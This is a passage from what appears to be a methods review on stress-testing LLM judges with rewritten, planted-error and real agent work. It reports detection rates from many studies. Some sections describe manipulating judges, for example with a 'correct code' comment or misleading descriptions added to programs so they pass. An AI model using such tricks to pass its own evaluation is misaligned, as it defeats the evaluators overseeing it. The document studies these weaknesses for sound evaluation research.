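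Sixteen transcripts are too few to establish this contrast. The 95% interval for Opus on faulty transcripts runs from 44% to 86%, and Gemini's runs from 64% to 97%. The two judges differ by three transcripts on each test. Even if they disagreed on only those three, all three would favor the same judge by chance one time in four. The sample does rule out that either judge passes everything or fails everything, because such a judge would have scored zero in one of the two columns.

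### Markdown and plain prose

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) studied a more visible change of layout. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 answers in two versions with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. Each judge compared the two versions in both orders and could choose either or declare a tie, which was the right verdict. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so it runs from −1 to 1.

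| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown can make a text easier to read, so preferring it is not necessarily a fault. The judges' preference was strongest on mathematical, factual and technical questions, where structure helps most, and weakest on creative writing. To see whether people shared it, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The two readers agreed on only about half the pairs, so they are a weak standard for comparison. The 40-point gap for the most extreme judge is probably real, but the smallest gap among these judges, 17 points, could be chance.

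Comparing two equally good answers reveals preferences that might not matter in other settings. A judge that grades one answer at a time against a rubric could pass both versions. The experiment shows that formatting can decide a close comparison, but it did not test whether formatting can make a judge accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one.

For the length test, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to expand 50 short answers without adding new facts, but 16 came out shorter than the originals. A word count revealed this, and Soumik scored each pair by its actual lengths. A word count cannot confirm, however, that an expansion adds nothing of substance. As a control, a script cut 25 long answers to about 40% of their length, which removes substance, and all five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Judges that favour padding can therefore still detect missing content.

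Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict reduced its preference for markdown without removing it, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

### Names and comments in code

Code permits a cleaner test, because comments and variable names do not affect what a program does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each. After deleting the comments from these 2,000 programs, they made six kinds of variant. One kind replaces the variable names with strings of 24 random letters, and another adds a function that the program never calls. The other four only add comments, which state that the code is correct, that an expert wrote it, that a beginner wrote it, or that it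 performs a different task from its real one.

The researchers checked the variants by compiling them. Because a language model had written the misleading task descriptions, three of the researchers also read the variants containing them to confirm that the code was intact. Compiling alone is a weak check. If the renaming missed one use of a variable, a Python program will still compile but crash when it reaches that line, so running the variants on the contest's test cases would be safer.

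Six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, saw the task and the program but no reference solution. None was robust. These results are for Python:

| Judge and edit | Correct programs passed | Faulty programs failed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, misleading description | 84.7% → 60.5% | 63.1% → 82.5% | 74% → 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, random names | 79.7% → 84.3% | 63.5% → 51.8% | 72% → 68% |
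| Llama 3.1 70B, "correct code" comment | 49.0% → 83.3% | 83.5% → 58.1% | 66% → 71% |

In every row the two error rates move in opposite directions, so the edits mostly changed how lenient the judge was and had much less effect on its ability to tell correct programs from faulty ones. If the researchers had altered only correct programs, random variable names would have appeared to improve Gemini's grading. The words "correct code" raised Llama's balanced accuracy because that judge had been too strict, failing half of all correct programs. Llama still broke the invariance obligation, and anyone who knew of the weakness could exploit it.

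The "correct code" comment and the misleading descriptions shifted accuracy the most, by about 16 and 15 points on average, compared with 4.3 for renaming and 3.1 for a single unused function. But small effects can add up. When each Python program contained eight unused functions, Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 53% of the faulty programs, up from 37%. Longer random names also made Gemini more lenient, starting at two letters.

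Moon and colleagues had Gemini write test cases before giving its verdict. This cut the effect of misleading descriptions from about 12 points to 3, but the "correct code" comment remained nearly as effective on correct programs, and accuracy on unaltered code fell from 72% to 67%. The judges tested are now old, and they had no reference solution, so the results may not hold for judges that have one. A reference might keep the judge focused on what the program should do, or it might make unusual names stand out by comparison.

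Adding a false comment to a program should leave its grade unchanged only if the rubric ignores comments. A code reviewer could reasonably reject a program whose comments describe the wrong task. One test in *Bias in the Loop* avoids this problem by leaving the program unchanged and attaching a separate, confident justification that contains a logical flaw.

### Reordered, merged and missing steps

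Two competent people often break a task into different steps. Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) built *WorkflowPerturb*, a large test based on such differences, after two years of running a Microsoft system that turns troubleshooting guides into automated workflows. Engineers using that system had to decide whether each regenerated workflow was still equivalent to the approved one. The test starts from 4,973 reference workflows, each a set of steps with arrows showing which must come before which. Language models altered 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps in three ways, producing 44,757 variants.

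Of the three alterations, paraphrasing steps is harmless, deleting them does damage, and merging them is disputable. A merged step should still contain every action, but Kanda and colleagues count merging as damage in proportion to the number of steps altered, because a step in their system often corresponds to one use of a tool. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, scored each variant against its reference, and the scores are rescaled here to run from 0 to 1. Each variant also has a score from BLEU, an older measure of shared wording.

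| Alteration | Judge at 10% / 30% / 50% | BLEU at 10% / 30% / 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased steps (harmless) | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.85 / 0.66 / 0.50 |
| Merged steps (disputable) | 0.65 / 0.41 / 0.37 | 0.87 / 0.71 / 0.51 |
| Deleted steps (damaging) | 0.64 / 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.79 / 0.52 / 0.29 |

Rewording had almost no effect on the judge's scores, whereas BLEU gave about the same score to a workflow with half its steps paraphrased as to one with 30% of its steps missing. But the judge scored workflows with merged steps nearly as low as incomplete ones. Those low scores are justified if the rubric requires one tool per step. If it requires only the right actions in the right order, the judge penalized correct work for differing from the reference. This was more likely because the judge's instructions were to match the steps of the two workflows, look for missing or extra ones, and reserve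 the top score for a "perfect match".

The severity labels are also less precise than they look. The median workflow has six steps and the suite always alters at least one, so a "10%" change usually affects one step in six. The percentage also doesn't reflect how much the deleted step mattered.

Scripts checked every variant by counting the steps or the changed descriptions. On the first attempt, 18% of deletions, 28% of merges and 45% of paraphrases failed this check, and further attempts, some with other models, reduced the failures to 1.3% or less. Counting can't detect a change of the wrong kind, so Kanda and colleagues read 90 variants and found one such defect, a merge that kept the instruction to print a shipping label but lost the instruction to send the package. One defect in 90 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%, and all 90 variants came from one of the suite's seven sources.

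Splitting a step can change its meaning. "Heat and stir for five minutes" is not equivalent to "heat for five minutes, then stir for five minutes", although both mention the same actions.

Unlike WorkflowPerturb, *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) includes reordering. It uses chatbot answers to instructions with several constraints. Human annotators labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no" according to whether the answer met it. A language model then paraphrased each answer and, separately, rearranged its independent parts. Of 282 proposed variants, the annotators kept the 201 that left every label unchanged. Most of the rejected variants came from answers with no room for a meaningful change, such as a floor plan drawn in text characters.

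A valid variant has to preserve the answer's faults as well as its merits. One instruction in the set asks for two sentences without the letter "e", and the answer includes "A fox hops near a lone tree." Swapping the two sentences is harmless. Changing "near a lone tree" to "by an oak" would keep nearly the same meaning but fix the fault, so the correct label would change from "no" to "yes".

### A different method

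All of these suites keep the original's basic method, so none of them would show how a judge treats the loan program that simulates payments month by month. A language model can easily write a solution of that kind, but the testers cannot reuse the original's label for it, as they could for a copy with an extra blank line. They have to establish the new program's correctness separately.

Algebra can confirm that a restructured version of the loan program is as correct as the original. For a spreadsheet or report, an expert has to grade the new version, so labeling the variant takes as much work as labeling a real agent attempt.

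Using a second model to screen these variants can bias the test. If that model also relies on resemblance to the reference, it will reject correct solutions that look different from it. The remaining variants will be only those that such a judge already accepts, so the judge being tested will appear robust.

### Changed verdicts and wrong verdicts

An original answer and its correctness-preserving variant have the same right label. If the judge's verdict changes between them, at least one verdict must be wrong, but it may be the verdict on the original. Lee and colleagues could tell which was wrong because they had human labels for every constraint. When the wording or order of an answer changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 4.0% of its labels. Of the changes that affected whether a label was right, 69% corrected an earlier error and 31% introduced a new one. The split was almost even for Claude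 Sonnet 4.6, while for the small model Llama 3.2 3B, 40% were corrections and 60% were new errors. These percentages exclude the few changes that replaced one wrong label with another.

The effect on accuracy is therefore a difference between two quantities:

change in accuracy = share of labels corrected − share of labels spoiled

Gemini's accuracy was about 1.4 percentage points higher on the variants, although every changed label counts against it in an invariance test.

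The opposite case, a judge that is stable but wrong, is more dangerous because an invariance test will not detect it. In the table, macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes", "partial" and "no", so the two rarer labels count as much as the most common one. The last row shows a hypothetical judge.

| Judge | Labels changed by harmless edits | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 4.0% | 0.828 | 0.637 |
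| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 4.0% | 0.858 | 0.598 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.6% | 0.853 | 0.529 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.5% | 0.770 | 0.441 |
| Answers "yes" to everything | 0% | 0.850 | 0.306 |

The four real judges are about equally stable, but their macro-F1 scores range from 0.44 to 0.64. Qwen3.5-4B changed the fewest labels of any judge in the study but was poor at recognizing partly met constraints. Since 555 of the 653 constraints are labelled "yes", an imaginary judge that always answered "yes" would be more accurate than 8 of the 11 judge configurations that Lee and colleagues tested. Most of the real judges also labelled partly met constraints "yes" more often than "partial".

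Instability is still a useful warning that an individual verdict may be wrong. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) combined it with two measures of uncertainty and disagreement to predict when the majority verdict of a panel of judges was wrong. They varied the order of the answers and the rubric but didn't change the work being judged. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, the majority was wrong on 37% of items overall and on 24% of the half that the method ranked as safest. Ba and colleagues point out that models with similar training can share a bias, so a whole panel may agree on the same wrong answer.

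## Variants with a planted error

Planted-error variants can expose a judge that passes everything, which correctness-preserving variants cannot do. Because testers know the type and location of each planted error, they can also work out which kinds of error a judge misses.

### Planting an error step by step

Testers first list the types of error that the judge should catch. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested LLM judges that grade AI agents that look up results and place orders in electronic health records. Ghafouri's list had eight types of error, including using the wrong patient's record, getting a dose wrong by a factor of ten, and placing an order without first doing the required laboratory check.

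The starting work then needs screening for existing faults. Two agents attempted each of Ghafouri's 315 tasks twice. The benchmark's own grader accepted fewer than half of the 1,260 runs, and a run also had to pass a stricter set of coded checks to qualify. Of the 193 clean runs in the final set, agents produced 137 and a script produced 56. The script produced 32 of the 34 runs that order medication, so the dose errors are mostly in scripted runs.

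Screening of the originals can be lighter when testers only check whether a planted error lowers the judge's score. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) required only that the original not already contain the target error at the place they meant to edit. Any other fault appears in both versions, so it should not affect the comparison as long as the original's score has room to fall.

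The testers, or more often a language model following their instructions, then change one thing in one place and keep the result plausible. In a report on selenium in crops, Wang and colleagues changed "selenate" to "selenite", which is a different compound. In another report, they swapped two citation numbers. If the edit changes something an agent did, the rest of the transcript should change to match. Ghafouri reran altered data requests on a fresh server, so the transcript showed the server's real responses. Wang and colleagues left the surrounding steps unchanged, so a judge might notice that later steps do not fit the altered one without recognizing the error itself.

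Before using a variant, testers confirm that the planted error is present, that the original does not contain it, and that the edit introduced no other serious error. In *Time to REFLECT*, two annotators made these checks for every pair and agreed with a kappa of 0.86.

The judge then grades both versions separately. If it grades several criteria, testers should also check the verdicts on criteria the planted error did not target. In *MTVA-Bench*, Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) made nine pairs of simulated phone calls handled by an AI agent, with one planted change in each pair, and graded every call three times. Each change moved the verdict it targeted, but 5 of the 12 untargeted conversation ratings also moved, partly because one behaviour can affect two criteria.

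### Why the edit must be small

If the faulty version is also shorter or clumsier than the original, a judge can prefer the original without noticing the error. One variant from Wang and colleagues removes the explanation of how a financial model works, which cuts the passage from 98 words to 41. The shorter passage is less complete, but a judge that always preferred the longer text would get credit for catching the omission.

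An omission nearly always shortens the work, and more careful editing cannot prevent this. Testers can balance it by including errors that make the work longer. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines nine ways to damage an agent's transcript. Eight corrupt, remove or insert something, such as a tool's name, an argument, a result or the whole second half of the run. The ninth appends redundant repeated steps, which makes the damaged version longer than the original. A judge that favours length would correctly reject a run missing its second half but wrongly prefer a padded one.

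KC reports results only for the text version of the test, with one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. The judge preferred the padded text in 3 of 40 English comparisons and 10 of 40 Hindi ones. The transcript version assumes that every alteration makes a run worse, which may not always hold. For example, dropping an intermediate step does no harm if the agent didn't need it.

Small edits create a different shortcut when the judge also receives the original as its reference solution. The faulty version differs from the reference only where the error is, so a judge can find the error by comparing the two texts, without understanding the subject. Only harmless changes would expose such a judge, as with the strict resemblance judge in the loan example.

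### Controls

A planted-error suite needs two controls. Unmodified originals show how often the judge flags correct work, and harmless edits show whether it reacts to the editing itself, for example to the style of the model that wrote the variants. Ghafouri included 60 harmless edits, which reordered the fields of a request or added a trailing zero to a number.

If a test included only the faulty versions, a judge that flags half of all work at random would appear to catch half of the planted errors. Ghafouri therefore reports the difference between the flag rate on faulty runs and the flag rate on the clean runs they came from, as Mohammadi recommends. This difference, called paired discrimination, is about zero for a random judge.

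Ghafouri planted 416 errors and gave six judges different amounts of evidence. The results below are for judges with instructions to check each step.

| What the judge receives | Discrimination when the error leaves the final answer unchanged | Discrimination when it changes the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The above and the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
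| The above and the responses from the health records | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The above and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When the judges saw only the task and the answer, they flagged faulty runs about as often as correct ones. Someone who tested only the faulty runs would have concluded that these judges catch about half of all clinical errors. Showing the judges the responses from the health records reduced false alarms the most, from 39% to 7%. Showing them the agent's own reasoning did not help overall and made misreported clinical values harder to catch, perhaps because the reasoning can repeat the false value and make it look better supported.

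### An early version of the method

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes most of this procedure for chatbot answers, under the name FBI. GPT-4 Turbo answered 500 prompts and then introduced errors into its answers. The errors fell into 22 categories, covering factual accuracy, reasoning, instruction following and long-form writing. One category is a changed formula, such as 2πr in place of πr², and another is a wrong final result after correct working.

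Graduate students compared each altered answer with its original and classed it as valid, invalid or "score invariant", meaning that the change should not lower the score. Edits that turned out to be harmless became controls. Together with some paraphrases, they made up 516 of the suite's 2,400 altered answers, leaving 1,884 with a planted error.

The five judges missed more than half of the quality drops on average, including many simple spelling and grammar errors. They did better with a reference answer. Sometimes a judge described the error correctly in its explanation but did not lower the score, so its verdicts need to be checked as well as its explanations. The judges were models from 2024 or earlier, and their miss rate is now only of historical interest.

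### REFLECT

REFLECT, the benchmark in *Time to REFLECT*, applies the method to research agents, which search for sources over many steps and then write a report. It has 472 pairs of original and faulty work, covering 17 types of error. In 272 pairs, the faulty version contains process errors, which occur in the transcript. Of these pairs, 140 contain errors of reasoning, such as repeating a search that has already failed, and 132 contain errors in using tools or their results. The other 200 pairs contain outcome errors, which occur in the final report, such as an invented finding or a missing topic.

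Wang and colleagues took these types from earlier research, then checked them against natural agent runs. With help from a language model, they assigned each failure they found to one of the types or to a category for failures that fitted none. Their published examples show that the types occur in natural runs. In one run, an agent that could not open a paper on fruit-fly genetics kept trying to reach it through different websites and finally cited "recent large-scale genomic experiments" that it had never found.

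The examples support the list of types better than they support the planted errors. All the process examples come from runs on that one genetics question, and they illustrate the four types of reasoning error but none of the six types of tool error. Errors of the same type can also differ greatly in severity. For poor expression, the natural example is a report on Canadian weapons policy that collapses into strings of repeated words, while the planted example changes "admits" to "admit", a slip that a judge could reasonably ignore when scoring a long report.

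The judge scores each version separately and succeeds only if the original scores higher. Ties count as failures. The table shows success rates when the judge scored the whole transcript or report against a rubric.

| Judge | Reasoning errors | Tool errors | Report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
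| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

These rates are not comparable with the share of errors that a pass/fail judge catches. A judge that gives both versions the same score gets zero, so Qwen3-32B's zero does not mean that it preferred the faulty transcripts. A judge whose scores varied at random and rarely tied would succeed about half the time, so a rate near 50% could come from real sensitivity with many ties or from noise with few. Harmless edits would help to distinguish these two cases by showing how often scores fall when no error has been added, but all 472 pairs contain an error.

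Wang and colleagues also had four judges score transcripts one step at a time and reports one passage at a time. For transcripts, the judge received the question, the steps so far and the next step to score.

| Judge | Reasoning errors: whole transcript → single step | Report errors: whole report → single passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% → 55.7% | 38.0% → 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% → 55.4% | 32.5% → 56.9% |
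| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% → 21.4% | 39.5% → 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% → 20.0% | 14.5% → 34.0% |

The paper's main finding, that even the best judges stay below 55%, therefore applies to scoring the whole work at once. Every judge did better when scoring by step or passage, but part of the gain may come from the test's design, which shows the judge the altered step directly. In ordinary use nobody knows which step is faulty, so the judge would have to score every step and could raise a false alarm at each one.

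The errors a judge missed depended on how much it had to read. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at catching repeated searches, omitted evidence, incomplete coverage and poor expression when they scored a single step or passage, probably because a local fault has little effect on the score of a long document. They were better at catching shallow reflection when they scored the whole work, and also drift from the topic, since a passage that drifts from the question can look sound by itself.

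Claims without proper support were among the hardest tool-use errors to detect. GPT-5.4 caught 10 of 11 wrong tool choices but only 20 of 54 cases in which a claim did not match the retrieved sources. A judge that receives the report without the sources cannot detect that two citation numbers have been swapped.

Every judge in this comparison scored reports better with a rubric. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on single passages rose from 23.2% without a rubric to 56.9% with one. On transcripts the effect was mixed, and weaker judges sometimes did worse with a rubric.

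Success rates fell further when the judge had to score the original higher than each of four to seven faulty versions. Some drop is inevitable, since a single tie or reversal makes the whole group count as a failure. But developers often use judges in a similar way, generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

### Seeded failures in EverydayBench

Detection rates are much higher on a much narrower task. *EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents on everyday requests such as planning a trip or comparing products. Part of its evaluator judges whether the web page an agent cites for each factual claim supports that claim fully, partly or not at all. To test this part, Huang and colleagues planted four types of failure. Two replace the cited page, either with one from another website or with a less relevant page from the same site. The other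 two change a value, such as a price, or slightly change a name.

They also tested two simpler judges. One received a general prompt and gave a single overall score, and the other used the task's rubric without the separate claim checks.

| Planted failure | Cases | General prompt | Rubric only | Full evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page from another website | 116 | 97.4% | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Another page from the same site | 117 | 77.8% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
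| Changed value | 120 | 74.2% | 67.5% | 85.8% |
| Changed name | 119 | 73.9% | 79.8% | 90.8% |
| All planted failures | 472 | 80.7% | 83.1% | 90.7% |
| Unmodified controls flagged | 120 | not run | not run | 11.7% |

The full evaluator caught 428 of the 472 failures and wrongly flagged 14 of the 120 controls, a false-alarm rate of about 12% (95% interval about 7% to 19%). At these rates, if 5% of an agent's claims were unsupported, only about 29% of the evaluator's flags would be correct.

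The missing controls also limit the comparison between judges. The rubric-only judge caught more of the easiest failures than the full evaluator did, but without its false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether it is better at detecting failures or just more likely to flag any response.

The contrast with REFLECT probably has more to do with the task than with the models. EverydayBench's claim checker is given one claim and one page and answers one question. In REFLECT's harder setting, a judge must notice one altered step in a long transcript and change the overall score accordingly. Quoting a detection rate without describing the judge's task is therefore misleading.

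### Edits that fail to make the work wrong

The main weakness of the method is that some edits leave the work correct; these are called equivalent mutants. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in mathematics. The benchmark tests AI systems that translate steps of mathematical reasoning into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A faithful translation of a false step is also false, so the test needs false steps. To produce them, GPT-5.2 altered 12,784 steps from correct solutions.

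Three language models, including GPT-5.2 itself, then checked whether each altered step was false. On average, they found 2.2% of the edits ineffective. The rate was lowest for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and clearly higher for the harder sets, which include olympiad problems.

Cornish and colleagues suggest that harder statements are harder to make false. Asking for subtle errors probably adds to the difficulty. They told GPT-5.2 to avoid obvious mistakes and suggested changes such as turning "≤" into "<". That change leaves a true inequality true if the two sides can never be equal, which may be hard to determine in an olympiad problem. Simple rules can also leave a statement true, as when a script that changes numbers turned "17 is odd" into "13 is odd".

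Human annotators checked 219 of the edits and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 95.9% of them. In seven of the nine disagreements, GPT-5.2 had called an edit ineffective and the human disagreed, so Cornish and colleagues think the 2.2% rate of ineffective edits is more likely too high than too low. Removing every suspect edit changed none of their main results by more than 0.01.

Other kinds of work may have much higher rates, as code did in the Meta study. A mathematical statement is either true or false, while an omission from a report may or may not matter to the reader. If e is the share of planted errors that are ineffective, then

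measured detection rate = (1 − e) × true detection rate + e × false-fail rate

EverydayBench's evaluator flagged 90.7% of the planted failures and 11.7% of the controls. If 2.2% of the planted failures were ineffective, its true detection rate would be about 92.5%. If 10% were ineffective, the rate would be over 99%, and nearly all of the apparent misses would be correct verdicts.

Edits that fail to introduce an error are more common on hard problems, so a judge may appear to get worse as problems get harder even if it catches real errors equally well at every level. Testers who want to measure the effect of difficulty need to confirm separately at each level that the edits introduced errors.

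A planted error can also disappear after the testers have confirmed it if the evaluator rewrites the work before checking it. One translator that Cornish and colleagues tested turned the false step 2 × 54 = 118 into a formal statement with the correct value, 108, and the proof checker accepted it. Among translators trained specifically for the task, those that handled correct steps best were also the most likely to repair false ones.

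### What an average detection rate hides

An overall detection rate is an average over error types, weighted by how many of each type the testers planted. The errors that are easiest to detect are often also the easiest to plant, so they can dominate a suite. EverydayBench has nearly equal numbers of its four types, and the full evaluator leads the rubric-only judge by 90.7% to 83.1%. If 85% of the failures had instead cited a page from another website, and each of the other types made up 5%, both judges would score about 96% with the same detection rates for each type. Their 18-point gap on changed values would have almost no effect on the average.

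Leaving out a difficult type of fault also raises the measured detection rate. Mohammadi's best judge, which received every step of a simulated support agent's work, caught 86% of all planted faults. One of the six types added an invented promise to the agent's reply to the customer, and the judge caught only 9 of 50 of these. Without that type, its detection rate would have been 99%.

Even the detection rate for a single type of fault can mislead. The fifty invented promises used only four different sentences, so they are closer to four independent cases than to fifty. The judge flagged one of the sentences every time, which accounts for eight of its nine successes, and caught the other three once in 42 attempts. A suite that used only the sentence it always flagged would have given a perfect score to a judge that hardly ever checked the reply.

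An average also gives every error equal weight, however serious it is. Ghafouri graded the potential harm of each planted error by fixed rules, which no clinician had reviewed. Only 12 of the 416 errors were graded at the highest level, and 9 of those were wrong doses. A judge could miss all 12 and its overall detection rate would fall by less than three percentage points. MedGemma, a model with medical training, was the only one of the six judges to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. It also performed worse overall than the general-purpose model of the same size.

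Reporting each type separately solves these problems only for the types in the suite. When Huang and colleagues analyzed where four high-scoring agents lost points, the most common research failure was a claim that went beyond its source. In one case, an agent proposed a referral scheme with rewards ranging from a public mention to store credit, but the page it cited supported only the public mention. None of the four planted failures adds unsupported detail to an otherwise sound claim. The judge found the overreaching claims in this analysis, but its score on the planted failures doesn't show how many others it misses.

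## Real agent attempts that depart from the reference

Unlike a planted-error variant, a real agent attempt has no fault known in advance. The agent chose the structure, its mistakes may depend on one another, and nobody knows the right verdict until an expert grades the work or a program runs it.

An incorrect attempt is easier for a judge to catch when it contains several mistakes. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, asked twelve models to write complete plans for long tasks before carrying anything out. A judge sorted the errors into six types, such as breaking a constraint or misusing a tool. From its counts, incorrect plans had an average of about 1.3 types of error for GPT-5, the strongest model, and 2.1 for InternVL3.5-30B, the weakest. A judge needs to notice only one error to fail a plan. If it noticed each error half the time, it would fail 50% of plans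 with one error and 75% of plans with two. The detection rate on real attempts therefore depends on which models made them.

A judge can also fail such a plan for the wrong reason, by objecting to a harmless departure from the reference while missing the actual mistake. This error shows up in labels for each criterion or in a note of where each fault lies, but not in an overall pass or fail label.

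### Choosing the attempts

A random sample of attempts shows how often the judge errs in ordinary use, but it may contain few valid alternatives to the reference. Public leaderboards offer more. Many agents have submitted patches for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests for each, so testers can collect dozens of patches for the same issue. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) used 7,299 patches from 15 systems. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) used 35 agents on 250 of the issues. With many attempts at one issue, testers can compare how a judge treats different solutions without differences in issue difficulty affecting the results.

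Such a collection also contains natural duplicates, which can be used to test invariance without constructing examples. One issue is a request for a new default value for file permissions in Django, a framework for building websites. Four of the patches that Gerek and colleagues scored make the same effective change to the settings and nothing else. Three scored 0.76 out of 1 and the fourth scored 0.24.

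Testers can also look for errors where two evaluators disagree. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Judge, an agent that reads submitted code, compares it with the official fix and runs tests. Reviewers examined 371 submissions on which SWE-Judge and the benchmark's grading script disagreed. They sided with SWE-Judge on 366, with the script on 2 and with neither on 3. They also examined 86 submissions on which the two agreed, and upheld the shared verdict on 85.

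Checking disagreements is an efficient way to find errors, but it cannot give an overall error rate. The script was right on 0.5% of the disputed submissions because that sample left out nearly all the submissions the script graded correctly. Errors that both evaluators make can be found only in the agreement sample. One error in 86 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

### Establishing the right verdict

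Tests can label thousands of patches with little effort, but tests written around the reference may reject a valid alternative. When those tests supply the labels, the alternative is labeled faulty, so a judge that correctly passes it is scored as making a false pass, and one that rejects it for looking unfamiliar is scored as correct.

Plans, spreadsheets and reports usually have no tests, so people have to label them. A person can recognize an unfamiliar method as correct, but seeing the judge's verdict may influence the label. In the SWE-Cycle review, annotators saw SWE-Judge's scores and reasoning, and a language model's analysis of the disagreement, before they decided which side was right. This probably raised their agreement with the judge.

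SWE-Cycle's other human check has a similar weakness. It covered tasks in which an agent sets up the software, fixes the code and writes tests. Annotators gave their own scores and flagged where the judge had scored too high or too low, so they must have seen its scores at some stage. Their scores matched the judge's on 99.1% of 2,903 items. Experts working separately seldom agree so closely. Li reports that two experts agreed on 89.3% of the 84 attempts they both labelled in AgentRewardBench, a collection of attempts by web-browsing agents.

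It is safer to have two people independently label whether each attempt is correct, without seeing the judge's verdict or the agent's name. Each attempt also needs a separate label for how far it departs from the reference. Together, the two labels sort the attempts into the same four groups as the loan programs.

### Why valid alternatives need their own count

Sun and colleagues give their judge a reference plan but treat it as one workable solution. Their grading rules don't count a departure from it as an error if the plan is still feasible and meets the task's constraints. They tested the judge on 720 labelled instances. In 54 of these, the plan was correct but differed from the reference, and the judge agreed with people on 92.6% of those 54.

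The judge graded 50 of the 54 plans correctly and wrongly failed the other four, which were valid alternatives. The 95% interval for its agreement with the correct grade is 82% to 97%, so its true false-fail rate on such plans could be anywhere from 3% to 18%.

An overall score would hide even a much worse result. Only 54 of the 720 instances (7.5%) are valid alternatives, so a judge that rejected all 54 and graded everything else perfectly would still agree with people 92.5% of the time.

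A judge that passed every plan would score 100% on the valid alternatives, so testers should compare a judge's score on them with its results on faulty plans that also depart from the reference.

### Showing the judge the reference

Researchers disagree about whether the judge should see a reference solution. Some worry that it will match the work against the reference and reject other routes. Something like this may have happened with the troubleshooting workflows, where GPT-4o scored plans with merged steps nearly as low as plans with missing steps. Others argue that a reference shows the judge what a complete solution involves, so that it can recognize an incomplete one.

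Guan and colleagues had SWE-Judge grade the same submissions once with the official fix and once without it. SWE-Judge awards up to two points based on reading the code and up to two based on running it, and the pass threshold is half the maximum score. The error rates below treat the grading script's verdicts as ground truth.

| Task | False passes, with reference | False passes, without | False fails, with reference | False fails, without |
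|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the code | 8.7% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Writing tests for a fix | 35.2% | 34.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

On code fixes, the reference seems to prevent false passes while adding almost no false fails. Guan and colleagues conclude that it makes the judge more precise without making it more rigid. The effect on scores was larger in the tasks that combine all the stages, where the average score for code rose from 64.3% to 82.7% when the judge graded without the reference. Nearly all of the increase came from the points for reading the code rather than the points for running it.

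But the false-fail rates are weak evidence, because the scoring rule makes a false fail very unlikely. A patch that passes the official tests earns both points for running, which is half the maximum. The judge cannot fail that patch if half counts as a pass, and if a pass requires more than half, the patch needs only one point for reading. A judge could therefore deduct a point from every unfamiliar solution and still have a false-fail rate near zero.

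Using the script as ground truth also means that the false-fail rate is calculated only from submissions the script accepts. The rate therefore leaves out valid alternatives that the script rejects, even though the worry about references is about valid alternatives. The same paper also gives strong reasons to distrust the script. Reviewers sided with SWE-Judge in all 173 of the test-writing disputes they examined, yet the table lists its false-pass rate on those tasks as 35%. If the reviewers were right, most of those false passes were correct verdicts.

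In the paper's own example, an agent added a text filter to Django (issue django-16877). With the official fix available, SWE-Judge rated the agent's patch equivalent and gave it four points out of four. Without the fix, it gave the patch one point on the grounds that the agent had left merge-conflict markers, the lines that version-control software inserts where two edits clash, in a test file. Guan and colleagues regard the patch as correct and argue that the reference prevented an unfair verdict. But the script had given the patch zero, so the error table counts the four-point verdict as a false pass and the one-point verdict as correct.

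It is also unclear how much the reference contributed to the difference between the verdicts. Only one of the three points separating them came from reading the code. The other two came from running it, which should give the same result whether or not the judge has seen the official fix. Conflict markers cause a syntax error in a Python file, so they may have stopped the tests from running in one case and not the other.

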